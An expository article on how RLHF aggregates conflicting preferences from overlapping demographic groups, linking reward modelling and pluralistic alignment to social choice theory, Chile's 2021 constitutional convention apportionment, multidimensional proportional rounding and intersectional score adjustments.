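# Aggregating conflicting feedback from overlapping groups into one AI model policy

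## How a model learns from people who disagree, and what it could mean to represent them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers turned to it because nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Its modern form dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of the agents' play. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made it widely known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of post-training, the steps that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Much of the recent growth in post-training has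 been in training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Developers still depend on human preferences where people disagree about what a good answer is, because those cases have no answer key.

Those preferences come from people who belong to several groups at once. One person may be young, female and rural, and another old, male and rural. Whether a single model can represent all these groups in proportion depends on how training handles disagreement and on what "represent" means.

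### From comparisons to a policy

The InstructGPT recipe has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example exchanges, originally about 10,000 of them, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. Second, annotators, the people who judge model responses, read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a learned function that gives each response to a prompt a single score. Third, they adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores.

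The bridge from choices to scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(y) for the score of response y, and P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. The model assumes that

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a sum with one term per comparison, log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))). Each term is close to zero when the winner has a large lead, and it grows when the scores put the loser ahead.

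Now suppose that annotators choose y 70% of the time. The formula gives y a lead of about 0.85, whether every annotator picks y seven times in ten or seven annotators in ten always pick y and the other three never do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the method's assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared truth. The training data reinforces this assumption because each entry records a prompt, a winner and a loser, but not who chose. A rural minority that consistently disagrees can therefore produce the same data as annotators who are sometimes careless.

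The final step concerns the policy, which is the fine-tuned model seen as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Developers do not simply push the policy toward the highest score, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want and becomes unreliable far from the responses it learned from. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With π for the new policy, π₀ for the starting model and x for the prompt, they look for the policy that maximizes

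average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over responses drawn from π, and over prompts. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt it is the sum, over all responses, of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and rises as the new policy favors responses that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the price of drifting. (This is Lambert's convention; Halpern and colleagues attach β to the reward instead, so that a large β means the opposite.)

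If training finds the exact optimum, the resulting policy π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Each response's probability is thus proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

This factor has large consequences for minorities. If the starting model gives the two responses to the 70–30 prompt equal odds, then with β = 1 the trained policy gives the majority's response 70% of the time, matching the annotators. With β = 0.25 it gives that response 97% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 99.98%. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model differs between these cases, yet at the lowest setting the response preferred by three in ten annotators nearly disappears from the output. The match at β = 1 also depends on the starting model's equal odds. If the starting model had favored the majority's response nine to one, the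 policy would give it about 95% of the time. Halpern and colleagues use the term preference collapse for such concentration on a few high-scoring outputs.

### The policy as a budget

The probabilities a policy assigns to the possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so developers can in principle divide them up as a council divides a budget. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that a society could choose among distributions over responses rather than among single responses. They note that language models already answer with some randomness, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair because any one answer leaves out considerations on some side of the debate.

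The comparison with public budgets and parliaments is limited because all the members of a parliament sit at the same time, whereas a user sees one answer. Suppose a model gives every user the same lottery (a fixed probability distribution over responses), split 70–30 between two views. A minority user then gets an answer from her own side three times in ten, and a majority user seven times in ten. A group-conditioned policy, which may use different lotteries for users with different group memberships, could instead give every user her own side's answer every time. If 70% of users belong to the majority, the total output is still split 70–30, although users' experiences of the model are very different.

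### Marginals and intersections

Sharing anything out among groups requires a list of groups, and here overlap causes trouble. A marginal is the total share of one category on one dimension, such as all women or all rural residents. An intersection is the set of people who share a combination of categories, such as young rural women. Two panels can agree on every marginal and still have no type of member in common:

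| | Young women | Young men | Older women | Older men | All women | All young people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Panel B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A rule that requires only that five of the ten people be women and five be young allows both panels and the four between them.

Overlap also breaks the usual way of combining groups' opinions. When groups are separate and cover everybody, the population's opinion is the average of the groups' opinions, weighted by size. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that this formula does not carry over to overlapping groups. In Panel A, for example, the women and the young people are the same five people, who make up half of the panel. Giving each group half of the weight because each is half of the panel therefore counts only the young women's opinions and leaves out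 the older men's.

A model can also match the overall split while misrepresenting the groups within it. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size favor option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two groups' opinions. It is off by 0.6 for each group, but its overall split of 50–50 is correct. The same can happen with intersections of groups. If young women and older men favor A at 80%, young men and older women favor it at 20%, and all four intersections are the same size, then support for A is 50% among women, men, the young and the old. A model that swapped the 80% and 20% figures would be wrong about every intersection but right about each of these broader groups.

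Checking every intersection would catch this, but it can make the estimates worse because each group has fewer respondents. Two genders, four age bands and five regions make 11 marginals but 40 intersections, so a survey of 1,000 people would average 25 respondents per intersection. There is no general answer to how fine the groups should be. Institutions that must fill whole seats may also find that, with three dimensions, no allocation meets every target.

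### Three meanings of representation

Even once the list of groups is settled, a model can represent a group in several ways. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave three of them their usual names in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their example, half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep the present access.

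A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each response as often as the reference population would. Here that means arguing for broad expansion in 50% of its answers, for exemptions in 30% and for the present rules in 20%. This is the sense closest to proportional representation in a parliament, since it divides the policy's probability among views according to their support. It is unclear who the reference population should be for a general-purpose assistant with users all over the world. For many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people would give each answer. A common but harmful view would also appear as often as people express it, unless developers first rule out some responses as unreasonable.

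Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable view in its answer, so a resident who asks about the streets reads about all three positions every time. Earlier systems did this with one model for each community and another to summarize their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do it directly. Conitzer and colleagues use voting theory to propose a similar approach, in which a rule elects a few responses and lists them together as bullet points. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that a poor choice produces false balance. Including every view also leaves open how much space each one gets. An answer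 can mention the 20% position in one clause or give it as much room as the majority's.

Steerable pluralism means that the model can adapt faithfully to a stated perspective. If it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it answers the question about streets from that standpoint. A group-conditioned policy is steerable by group membership. The known danger is stereotyping. For example, a model told that a user is rural may produce a caricature of rural opinion. Sorensen and colleagues add that evaluators may need to test combinations of attributes as well as single ones.

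Overlapping membership affects the three senses differently. A distributional model can count each person once, so a young rural woman adds one person's weight however many groups she belongs to. Overton pluralism assigns no shares, so double counting doesn't arise, although a view held by a small intersection may have too little support to count as "reasonable". Overlap is hardest to handle in steering, because the model needs a rule for users whose groups disagree, and data on the exact combination may be scarce. Research has also covered the three senses unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 works by what the model was supposed to do and whose opinions set the standard. Nine steered models toward demographic subgroups and five matched subgroups' distributions of answers, but none covered a subgroup's range of views in the Overton sense.

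Researchers disagree about whether personalization belongs on the list. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism with a single user as the target. Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately, arguing that predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population. Their distinction seems better for the question of proportion. A model that agreed with every user would remove the need to decide each view's share, but it would rarely show anyone the other side. Halpern and colleagues report calls to limit personalization for that reason.

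Sorensen and colleagues cite their own experiments and earlier work as evidence that standard alignment may make models less pluralistic in the distributional sense. We would expect this from the arithmetic when β is small.

### Representation and welfare

Representing a group in any of these ways is different from making it well off, though the two are easy to confuse. Economists measure a group's welfare by the average utility of its members, where a member's utility is a number for how good an outcome is for them.

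In the 70–30 prompt, suppose everyone gets a utility of 1 from a response from their own side and 0 from one from the other side. A proportional lottery then gives majority members an average of 0.7 and minority members 0.3. If both sides value a compromise response at 0.8, a model that always gives the compromise makes everyone better off than the lottery does. It improves welfare, but it fails completely by the standard of proportional shares of favorites, because neither side's favorite ever appears. Which standard is right depends on what the answers are for. Someone who wants usable advice may be happy with the compromise, while someone who wants her community's position to keep appearing in the model's answers will no longer see it there.

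Welfare can be measured in different ways. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is 2 in both cases. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, ranks the even response higher. For one person from each half, the product is 4 for the even response and 3 for the other. Like a marginal, a group's average can hide differences within the group. For example, rural users can do well on average while young rural women do badly.

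Another difficulty is practical: comparisons record which response a person prefers but not how strongly. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses can produce the same data as one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Several results about training from feedback are impossibility theorems. Such a theorem starts from a list of requirements, each of them reasonable taken alone, and proves that no rule can meet them all. The model for the genre is Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, which belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Arrow asked how to turn individual rankings of some alternatives into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists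 five conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two (independence).

With more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five. Majority voting, for example, can produce circular preferences. If three people rank three alternatives as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no alternative is best.

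A theorem of this sort applies only when all its requirements are imposed, so one way out is to drop one, usually independence. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a person's ranking, violates independence. A voter who ranks A first can make A win by moving B from second place to last, even though nobody has changed their mind about A against B. The standard reward model also violates independence, since under idealized conditions it ranks responses just as the Borda count does. Another way out is to require the rule to work only for certain sets of preferences. For example, if people differ only in how hot they like their porridge, and each likes it less the further it is from their favorite temperature, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle.

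Collecting more information can also help. If people grade the alternatives on a shared scale, ranking them by median grade meets suitably restated versions of all of Arrow's conditions. Knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough unless one can also compare those strengths between people. For language models, according to Halpern and colleagues, collecting two comparisons per annotator instead of one can, under mild assumptions, reveal the whole mix of preference types in a population, and therefore the response that scores highest on any chosen measure of welfare.

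Another option is to choose a lottery over the alternatives instead of a single winner. In the circle of A, B and C, whichever alternative wins, a majority prefers another one. If a lottery gives each a one-third chance, no fixed alternative beats it on average, because each one wins against one of the three, loses to another and ties with itself.

Arrow's theorem implies less about RLHF than people sometimes suppose. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a full ballot from every voter. In RLHF, an annotator compares a few responses out of an unlimited supply, and training produces a scoring function that must also rate responses nobody has judged. They call it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is untenable, because which requirements are worth having depends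 on the decision at hand. The theorems that apply to reward models make assumptions closer to actual training, and each needs to be considered separately to decide which of its requirements one would give up.

### Groups that nobody named

The groups so far have all had labels. Voting theory instead uses cohesive coalitions, which are any sets of people who agree on some alternative, whether or not anyone named them in advance. Suppose n voters elect a committee of k members and each voter approves some of the candidates. *Metritocracy* (2025) describes a requirement called justified representation: if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, the committee must include someone whom at least one of them approves. With 100 voters and ten seats, any ten people who agree on a candidate qualify, whether they are young rural women or strangers with nothing else in common. Stronger versions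 give more seats to larger coalitions that agree on more. Groups can overlap without causing a problem, because the requirement covers every possible coalition at once and nobody has to choose between counting by age and counting by gender. But a named group whose members do not agree on anything gets no guarantee as a group, however large. The approach also needs more information than training usually collects. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that such guarantees typically assume approval ballots or complete rankings. An annotator who has compared a handful of responses has provided neither.

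## Chile's 2021 convention: dividing seats by party, district and gender at once

Mass protests broke out in Chile in October 2019. A month later the main political parties agreed to rewrite the constitution, and 78% of voters then approved the plan in a referendum. In May 2021 Chileans elected a convention to write the new text. The electoral law fixed the number of seats for each of 28 districts, divided them among political lists according to votes, and required a balance of women and men. Each member therefore counted toward three totals, one each for district, list and gender. Unlike voting theory's cohesive coalitions, these groups were named in advance, and seats could not be split into fractions.

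### Rounding in one and two dimensions

Apportionment, which turns vote shares into whole numbers of seats, is awkward even when seats are divided only by party. In *Multidimensional political apportionment*, Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo (2022) give an example with ten seats and three parties that win 129, 102 and 69 votes. The parties' exact shares are 4.3, 3.4 and 2.3 seats, and rounding them all down leaves one seat unfilled.

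Divisor methods multiply every party's votes by the same multiplier, chosen so that the rounded results add up to ten seats. The Jefferson/D'Hondt method rounds down. A multiplier of 0.039 gives 5.03, 3.98 and 2.69, so the parties get 5, 3 and 2 seats. The Webster/Sainte-Laguë method rounds to the nearest whole number. A multiplier of about 0.0347 gives 4.48, 3.54 and 2.39, so the parties get 4, 4 and 2 seats. Both results count as proportional because each applies a single multiplier and a fixed rounding rule to every party.

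Michel Balinski and Gabrielle Demange extended this idea to two dimensions in 1989, with one multiplier for each party and one for each district. Suppose the same votes come from two districts with five seats each, and the parties must still get 5, 3 and 2 seats in total. Cembrano and colleagues solve this case with downward rounding:

| | District 1 (× 0.5) | District 2 (× 1) | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|
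| Party 1 (× 0.07) | 84 votes → 2.94 → 2 seats | 45 votes → 3.15 → 3 seats | 5 |
| Party 2 (× 0.06) | 69 votes → 2.07 → 2 seats | 33 votes → 1.98 → 1 seat | 3 |
| Party 3 (× 0.07) | 42 votes → 1.47 → 1 seat | 27 votes → 1.89 → 1 seat | 2 |
| Total seats | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Party 1 gets two seats for 84 votes in district 1 and three seats for 45 votes in district 2. A vote in district 2 has to count for more because district 1 cast 195 votes for its five seats and district 2 cast only 105.

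This biproportional method always works if every party has votes in every district, and its result is essentially unique. Several Swiss cantons use it, including Zurich. Demange later asked whether it could cover a third dimension, with a proposal in mind to also divide the seats in the parliament of the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina among Bosniacs, Croats and others.

### What goes wrong with a third dimension

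With three dimensions, each cell of the table is an intersection, such as the women of one party in one region. Its votes get three multipliers, one for the party, one for the region and one for the gender. *Multidimensional Apportionment through Discrepancy Theory*, an earlier version of the same paper by Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo, gives a small example in which no set of multipliers works. The example has ten seats, and each party, region and gender must get five.

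| | Party 1, region 1 | Party 1, region 2 | Party 2, region 1 | Party 2, region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for women | 81 | 40 | 50 | 54 |
| Votes for men | 66 | 53 | 81 | 48 |
| Seats for women | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seats for men | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

There are 104 different tables of whole numbers that meet the totals, but none of them follows from the votes by multipliers and rounding. Cembrano and colleagues prove that a proportional table would also have to minimize a certain function. The seats shown above give the lowest value of the 104, so only that table needs checking.

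Arithmetic shows why it fails under downward rounding. A cell with two seats must have scaled votes of at least 2, and a cell with one seat must have scaled votes of at most 2. Take three of the one-seat cells: party 2's women in region 2 (54 votes), party 1's men in region 2 (53) and party 2's men in region 1 (81). The product of their scaled votes can be at most 8. Now take two of the two-seat cells, party 1's women in region 1 (81) and party 2's men in region 2 (48), and count the second one twice. The product of these scaled votes must be at least 8. Both products contain the same multipliers: party 1's once and party 2's twice, region 1's once and region 2's twice, the women's once and the men's twice. The first product of votes must therefore be no larger than the second, but the first is 54 × 53 × 81 = 231,822 and the second is 81 × 48 × 48 = 186,624, so no multipliers can satisfy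 both bounds. The paper's proof covers all the usual rounding rules, including Webster's.

It is also hard in general to tell whether a given election has a proportional table. Cembrano and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete with three or more dimensions, which means that no known algorithm answers it quickly in every large case. They do this by reducing a classic puzzle to it. The puzzle starts with three equally large sets of people and a list of permitted trios, each with one member from each set, and asks whether trios can be chosen so that everyone is in exactly one. In the corresponding election, each permitted trio gets one vote and each person is entitled to one seat, so any proportional apportionment solves the puzzle. Most cells in this construction may have no votes, and real elections are usually much less extreme. When the number of groups in each dimension is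 fixed, an efficient algorithm exists.

### Missing the totals by a seat

Proportional tables exist again if the totals may be slightly off. Let u_ℓ be the largest number of seats by which any group in dimension ℓ may miss its total. The main theorem of Cembrano and colleagues guarantees a table that obeys the multipliers in every cell whenever

1/(u₁ + 2) + 1/(u₂ + 2) + … + 1/(u_d + 2) ≤ 1,

where d is the number of dimensions. It needs one mild extra assumption: if fractions of seats were allowed, some table would meet all the totals without giving seats to intersections that have no votes. This holds, for example, if every intersection has at least one vote.

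| Dimensions | Permitted misses | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0, 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| Three | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 |
| Three | 0, 2, 2 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 |
| Three | 0, 1, 4 | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1 |
| Four | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 |
| Four | 0, 2, 3, 18 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/20 = 1 |

The first row is Balinski and Demange's result. With three dimensions and no misses, the sum would be 3/2, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Exact totals in two of the three dimensions are not always possible, however large a miss is allowed in the third. In 2022, it was unknown whether misses of 0, 1 and 1 are always enough. The problem is easier when one dimension has only two groups. If that dimension must be exact, misses of 1 and 3 are enough for the other two dimensions. With four dimensions, misses of 2, 3 and 4 are enough for the other three.

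The proof first allows fractional seats. Under downward rounding, the t-th seat in a cell has weight log(t/votes), which is lower in cells with more votes, and a linear program finds the table with the lowest total weight that meets the required totals. If a cell in that table has a fractional number of seats, its scaled votes fall exactly at the threshold between rounding up and rounding down. Either choice is therefore compatible with the multipliers, and the rest of the proof chooses between them so that the totals barely change.

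The solution adapts a method from discrepancy theory that József Beck and Tibor Fiala published in 1981. The algorithm repeatedly shifts fractions between cells until at least one more cell becomes whole, keeping a group's total fixed as long as the group has at least u_ℓ + 2 fractional cells. Each fractional cell belongs to one group per dimension, so if there are F fractional cells, at most F/(u_ℓ + 2) groups in dimension ℓ have fixed totals. Under the theorem's condition, that gives at most F equations in F unknowns, and if there are exactly F, some are redundant. The algorithm can therefore always shift the fractions without changing the fixed totals. Once a group has only u_ℓ + 1 fractional cells left, the algorithm no longer keeps its total fixed. Rounding those cells changes the total by less than u_ℓ + 1 seats, and since the totals are whole numbers, by at most u_ℓ.

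This procedure limits the error for each group but not for the whole assembly, which could end up with a few seats too many or too few. Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo (2025), in *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets*, also limit that error under the same condition. If one dimension has fixed totals and no permitted misses, the assembly is exactly the right size. If women and men have fixed totals and each may miss by one, the size is off by at most two. Looser limits on the groups can also help. With three dimensions and permitted misses of 2, 2 and 2, the sum falls to 3/4 and the size is again off by at most two.

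### The convention's votes under other rules

The convention had 155 members. Ten Indigenous peoples chose 17 of them in a parallel election. The other 138 seats were divided among districts, which had three to eight seats each. More than 1,300 candidates stood, on 70 lists or as independents, and each voter picked one candidate in their own district.

Chile's rules divided each district's seats among the lists by the Jefferson/D'Hondt method, then divided each list's seats among its parties the same way. Each party's seats provisionally went to its candidates with the most votes. A district with an even number of seats had to elect equal numbers of women and men, and one with an odd number could have a gap of at most one. If the provisional winners didn't meet this requirement, officials removed the winner with the fewest votes from the overrepresented gender. The seat went to the losing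 candidate of the other gender with the most votes in the same party, or in the same list if the party had none. Officials repeated this until the district was balanced.

*Proportional Apportionment* (Cembrano, Correa and colleagues, 2021) recounts the votes under five other methods. One still allocates seats within each district but replaces the gender correction with a biproportional allocation by list and gender. This gives every list as many seats as the actual rules did. The other four allocate all seats nationally, by list, district and gender at once. National votes determine each list's total, the law determines each district's, and women and men get half of the seats each. Three of these four methods also add a threshold of 3% of the national vote, a guaranteed seat for the candidate with the most votes in each district, or both.

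The seat shares in Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems*, correspond to these numbers of seats:

| List | Votes | Actual rules | Three-way table | With threshold | With district winners | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (XP) | 22.8% | 37 | 33 | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Left (YQ) | 20.7% | 28 | 30 | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Lista del Pueblo (independents) | 18.3% | 27 | 27 | 28 | 26 | 27 |
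| Center-left (YB) | 16.0% | 25 | 23 | 25 | 23 | 24 |
| Independientes No Neutrales | 8.7% | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| XA | 3.8% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All others | 9.7% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 4 |

(The percentages leave out lists that would have won nothing under any of the methods.)

List XA came sixth nationally but won no seats, because its votes were not concentrated enough in any one district. The three-way table would have given it five. The right-wing alliance won 37 seats, about five more than its share of the vote warranted, and would have won 33 under the table. The table would also have seated 69 men and 69 women, instead of the 70 men and 68 women elected.

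A common measure of disproportionality, the Gallagher index, is the distance between vote shares and seat shares. Nationally, it is 4.6% for the actual rules and 1.8% for the plain three-way table. Within districts, the actual rules do better, averaging 14.5% compared with 18.5% for the three-way table. They also do better on gender within districts, where the 2022 paper reports an average gap between women and men of 0.5 seats, compared with 1.79 under the three-way table. But the local rule guarantees less gender balance nationally, since one-seat gaps in the districts could have added up to a difference of 14 seats between women and men. National totals seem more important for a body that writes one constitution for the whole country, though a legislature whose members mainly look after their districts might reasonably give priority to district results.

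The permitted misses were small in practice. The plain three-way table and the version with district winners met every total exactly. The two versions with a threshold were off by one seat on gender, for a split of 70 to 68. Cembrano and colleagues also ran the methods on 1,200 random sets of votes drawn from four distributions. In most cases, the methods needed no miss. In the rest, the gender totals were off by one seat, or very rarely by two or three. The district totals were always exact.

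To measure sensitivity to small changes, Cembrano and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which they multiplied each candidate's votes by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. On average, 2.37 seats moved from one list to another under the actual rules, and 0.68 under the three-way table. But when changes were counted district by district, 5.36 seats moved under the three-way table and 3.28 under the actual rules. A small shift of votes in one part of the country can change who represents another part, which may be hard to explain to the voters there. In the 2021 study, which used random factors of up to 20%, the three-way methods were also steadier in the national totals, especially those with a threshold.

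All of these comparisons reuse votes that people cast under the actual rules. With a national count, small groups would have had less reason to form joint lists, and voters might have chosen differently. Cembrano and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such strategic behavior.

### Matching several targets from a fixed pool

In *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation* (2018), Jérôme Lang and Piotr Skowron study a related problem that starts with a pool of candidates instead of votes. Each candidate has a value for each of several attributes, such as sex, age and profession, and each attribute has a target distribution. The task is to choose a committee of a given size that comes as close as possible to all the targets. With a single attribute, this is ordinary apportionment.

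If the pool has enough people with every combination of traits, the committee can meet any whole-number targets. For a committee of ten, one can label any five places "woman", any five "under 40" and any three "rural", then fill each place with someone who fits its labels. A real pool may have no rural woman under 40, and then choosing someone to meet one target can make another harder to meet.

Finding the best committee is NP-hard, and an example with many yes-or-no attributes shows why. Suppose each candidate speaks three of thirty languages, and a committee of ten must include exactly one speaker of each language. This is a version of exact cover, a well-known hard problem. With only a few attributes, the problem is much easier, because there are only a few dozen types of people and the only choice is how many of each to take.

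Lang and Skowron's targets cover only the totals for each party, district or gender, so they do not protect intersections of these groups. The multiplier methods protect intersections better because they start from the votes for each one, but rounding can still leave a small intersection without a seat.

### Exact shares

Before rounding, the multipliers define a table of exact fractional shares, which Cembrano and colleagues call the fair share. They prove that only one way of dividing seats satisfies three conditions:

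- If multiplying all the votes by one number already meets every total, the method does just that (exactness).
- If one takes out part of the table, along with the seats it received, and divides those seats again, nothing changes (consistency).
- If two groups in the same dimension have identical votes in every cell and the same total, they get identical shares (homogeneity).

Balinski and Demange had proved this for two dimensions, and the new result covers any number. Someone who dislikes the outcome therefore has to say which condition they would give up. Exactness and homogeneity are hard to dispute, but consistency is more open to doubt because it rules out any method that compensates for an injustice in one part of the table by adjusting another. The theorem also takes the totals as given, so it doesn't determine whether women should have half of the seats or a small district should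 have three.

According to Cembrano and colleagues, the fair share also minimizes the sum of f · (log(f/votes) − 1) over all cells, where f is a cell's share. Since the shares have a fixed sum, the fair share is the table with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the votes among all those that meet the totals. Statisticians have adjusted survey data to known population totals in this way since the 1940s. RLHF also uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, to keep a policy close to its starting model.

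### From seats to a model's answers

These papers are about elections and other allocations of indivisible things. None of them discusses language models, so what follows is an inference from their theorems.

The nonexistence result depends on seats being whole, so it does not apply to a lottery, where a probability can be any fraction. In the two-by-two-by-two example, the fair share assigns between 9.5% and 15.2% to each of the eight intersections, and exactly half to each party, region and gender. A policy could use those weights and meet every total. The same holds with more dimensions, as long as some table of fractions meets the totals. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that one model cannot represent overlapping groups in proportion.

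Rounding becomes necessary again when developers choose a fixed number of items. An assistant that always gives its most probable response is like an assembly with one seat for each prompt, and no rounding rule can make one seat proportional. A list of several answers is like a small committee. *Phragmén’s voting methods and justified representation* notes that apportionment is a special case of electing a committee by approval votes, in which each voter approves exactly the candidates of one party. If opinion on a question is split 50–30–20 and a model lists five answers, the exact shares are 2.5, 1.5 and 1 answers, and the Jefferson/D'Hondt method gives 3, 1 and 1. An error of one answer is a fifth of this list, whereas an error of one seat is less than 1% of the convention's 138 seats.

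Recruiting annotators also means choosing whole people, often from a pool that lacks some combinations of traits. Missing a quota by one person matters little here, since one person is only 0.1% of a panel of 1,000. Developers can also avoid the need for whole numbers by weighting the annotators' judgments until the total for each trait matches the population. But if no young rural women took part, giving other people more weight can correct the totals for women, young people and rural residents while young rural women's opinions are still missing.

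The more serious gap is that a seat table does not record what each group wants. In Chile's table, the entry for a list's women counts the votes for its female candidates, whether men or women cast them. The table does not show how women voted. This is tolerable in an assembly because its members go on to argue and vote for themselves on questions that nobody foresaw at the election. A training set that gives young rural women a 12% weight has no such members, so someone still has to learn which responses these women prefer, prompt by prompt, and decide what to do when they disagree with one another. Random dictatorship would turn the table into a lottery by drawing a person according to the weights and using her favorite response. But this requires knowing her favorite, which a few pairwise comparisons do not reveal.

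## Quotas on one identity at a time: selection by score and citizens' assemblies

Chile's law governed how votes became seats, but universities and employers more often score applicants and accept the highest scorers, and organizers of citizens' assemblies draw members by lot. Both methods tend to handle one trait at a time. An admissions office may adjust scores for gender and then for race, and an assembly may have one quota for women and another for young people. Such rules can meet the target for each trait and still leave some combinations, such as young women, far from their share of the population.

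### Separate adjustments to scores

*Affirmative Action with Multidimensional Identities* (Carvalho, Pradelski and Williams, *Management Science*, 2025) proves that adjusting scores for each trait separately almost never represents every intersection of traits proportionally. In the model, each applicant has a score and a list of yes-or-no traits, and a fixed share α of applicants can be accepted. The decision maker adjusts scores according to traits and accepts everyone whose adjusted score reaches a common threshold. The outcome is representative if each intersection's share of the accepted equals its share of the applicants, which happens exactly when every intersection has the acceptance rate α. Scores may differ between intersections for any reason, including social disadvantage and biased grading.

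When scores are adjusted for each trait separately, the bonuses for individual traits determine the bonus for their intersection. If women get *a* extra points and Black applicants get *b*, Black women must get *a* + *b*. An intersectional policy could give them a different bonus. The theorem also covers multiplying scores and many other adjustments, as long as their order doesn't matter.

The proof starts from each intersection's cutoff, the score that a share α of its members exceed. Write WM, WW, BM and BW for the cutoffs of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Acceptance rates are equal only if the adjustments move all four cutoffs to the same number. White men get no bonus, so that number must be WM. White women then need a bonus of exactly WM − WW, and Black men need WM − BM. This settles both a and b. Black women get the sum, which is right for them only if

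WM + BW = WW + BM.

The gap between Black and white applicants at the cutoff must be the same for women as for men. If it isn't, there are no more bonuses to adjust. Three traits give three bonuses for the seven intersections besides the baseline group, and ten traits give ten bonuses for 1,023 intersections.

"Almost never" means that where separate adjustments fail, they still fail after any small enough change in the scores, and where they succeed, an arbitrarily small change can make them fail. Each failing case also has a minimum error that separate adjustments cannot go below. Carvalho and colleagues extend the result to any other target shares. They also show that failure is typical even when every intersection but one gets its own adjustment and the remaining one gets the sum of the adjustments for its parts. These results don't determine how large the error is, and separate adjustments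 may do well enough if the racial gap is nearly the same for both genders.

The error is large in one of their examples, where half of the applicants are admitted and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Share of applicants | Average score | Accepted without adjustments | Separate bonuses | Accepted with separate bonuses | Bonuses that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
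| White men | 45% | 1 | 71% | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| White women | 45% | 0 | 32% | 0.925 | 49% | 1 |
| Black men | 5% | 0.25 | 42% | 0.375 | 37% | 0.75 |
| Black women | 5% | 0 | 32% | 1.3 | 63% | 1 |

The separate bonuses get both totals right, since half of the accepted applicants are women and 10% are Black. But the acceptance rate for Black men falls from 42% to 37%, despite their bonus. So many women now score highly that the threshold rises by 0.5, from about 0.46 to about 0.96, which is more than Black men's bonus of 0.375. A university that reports admissions only by race and by gender would not notice this drop.

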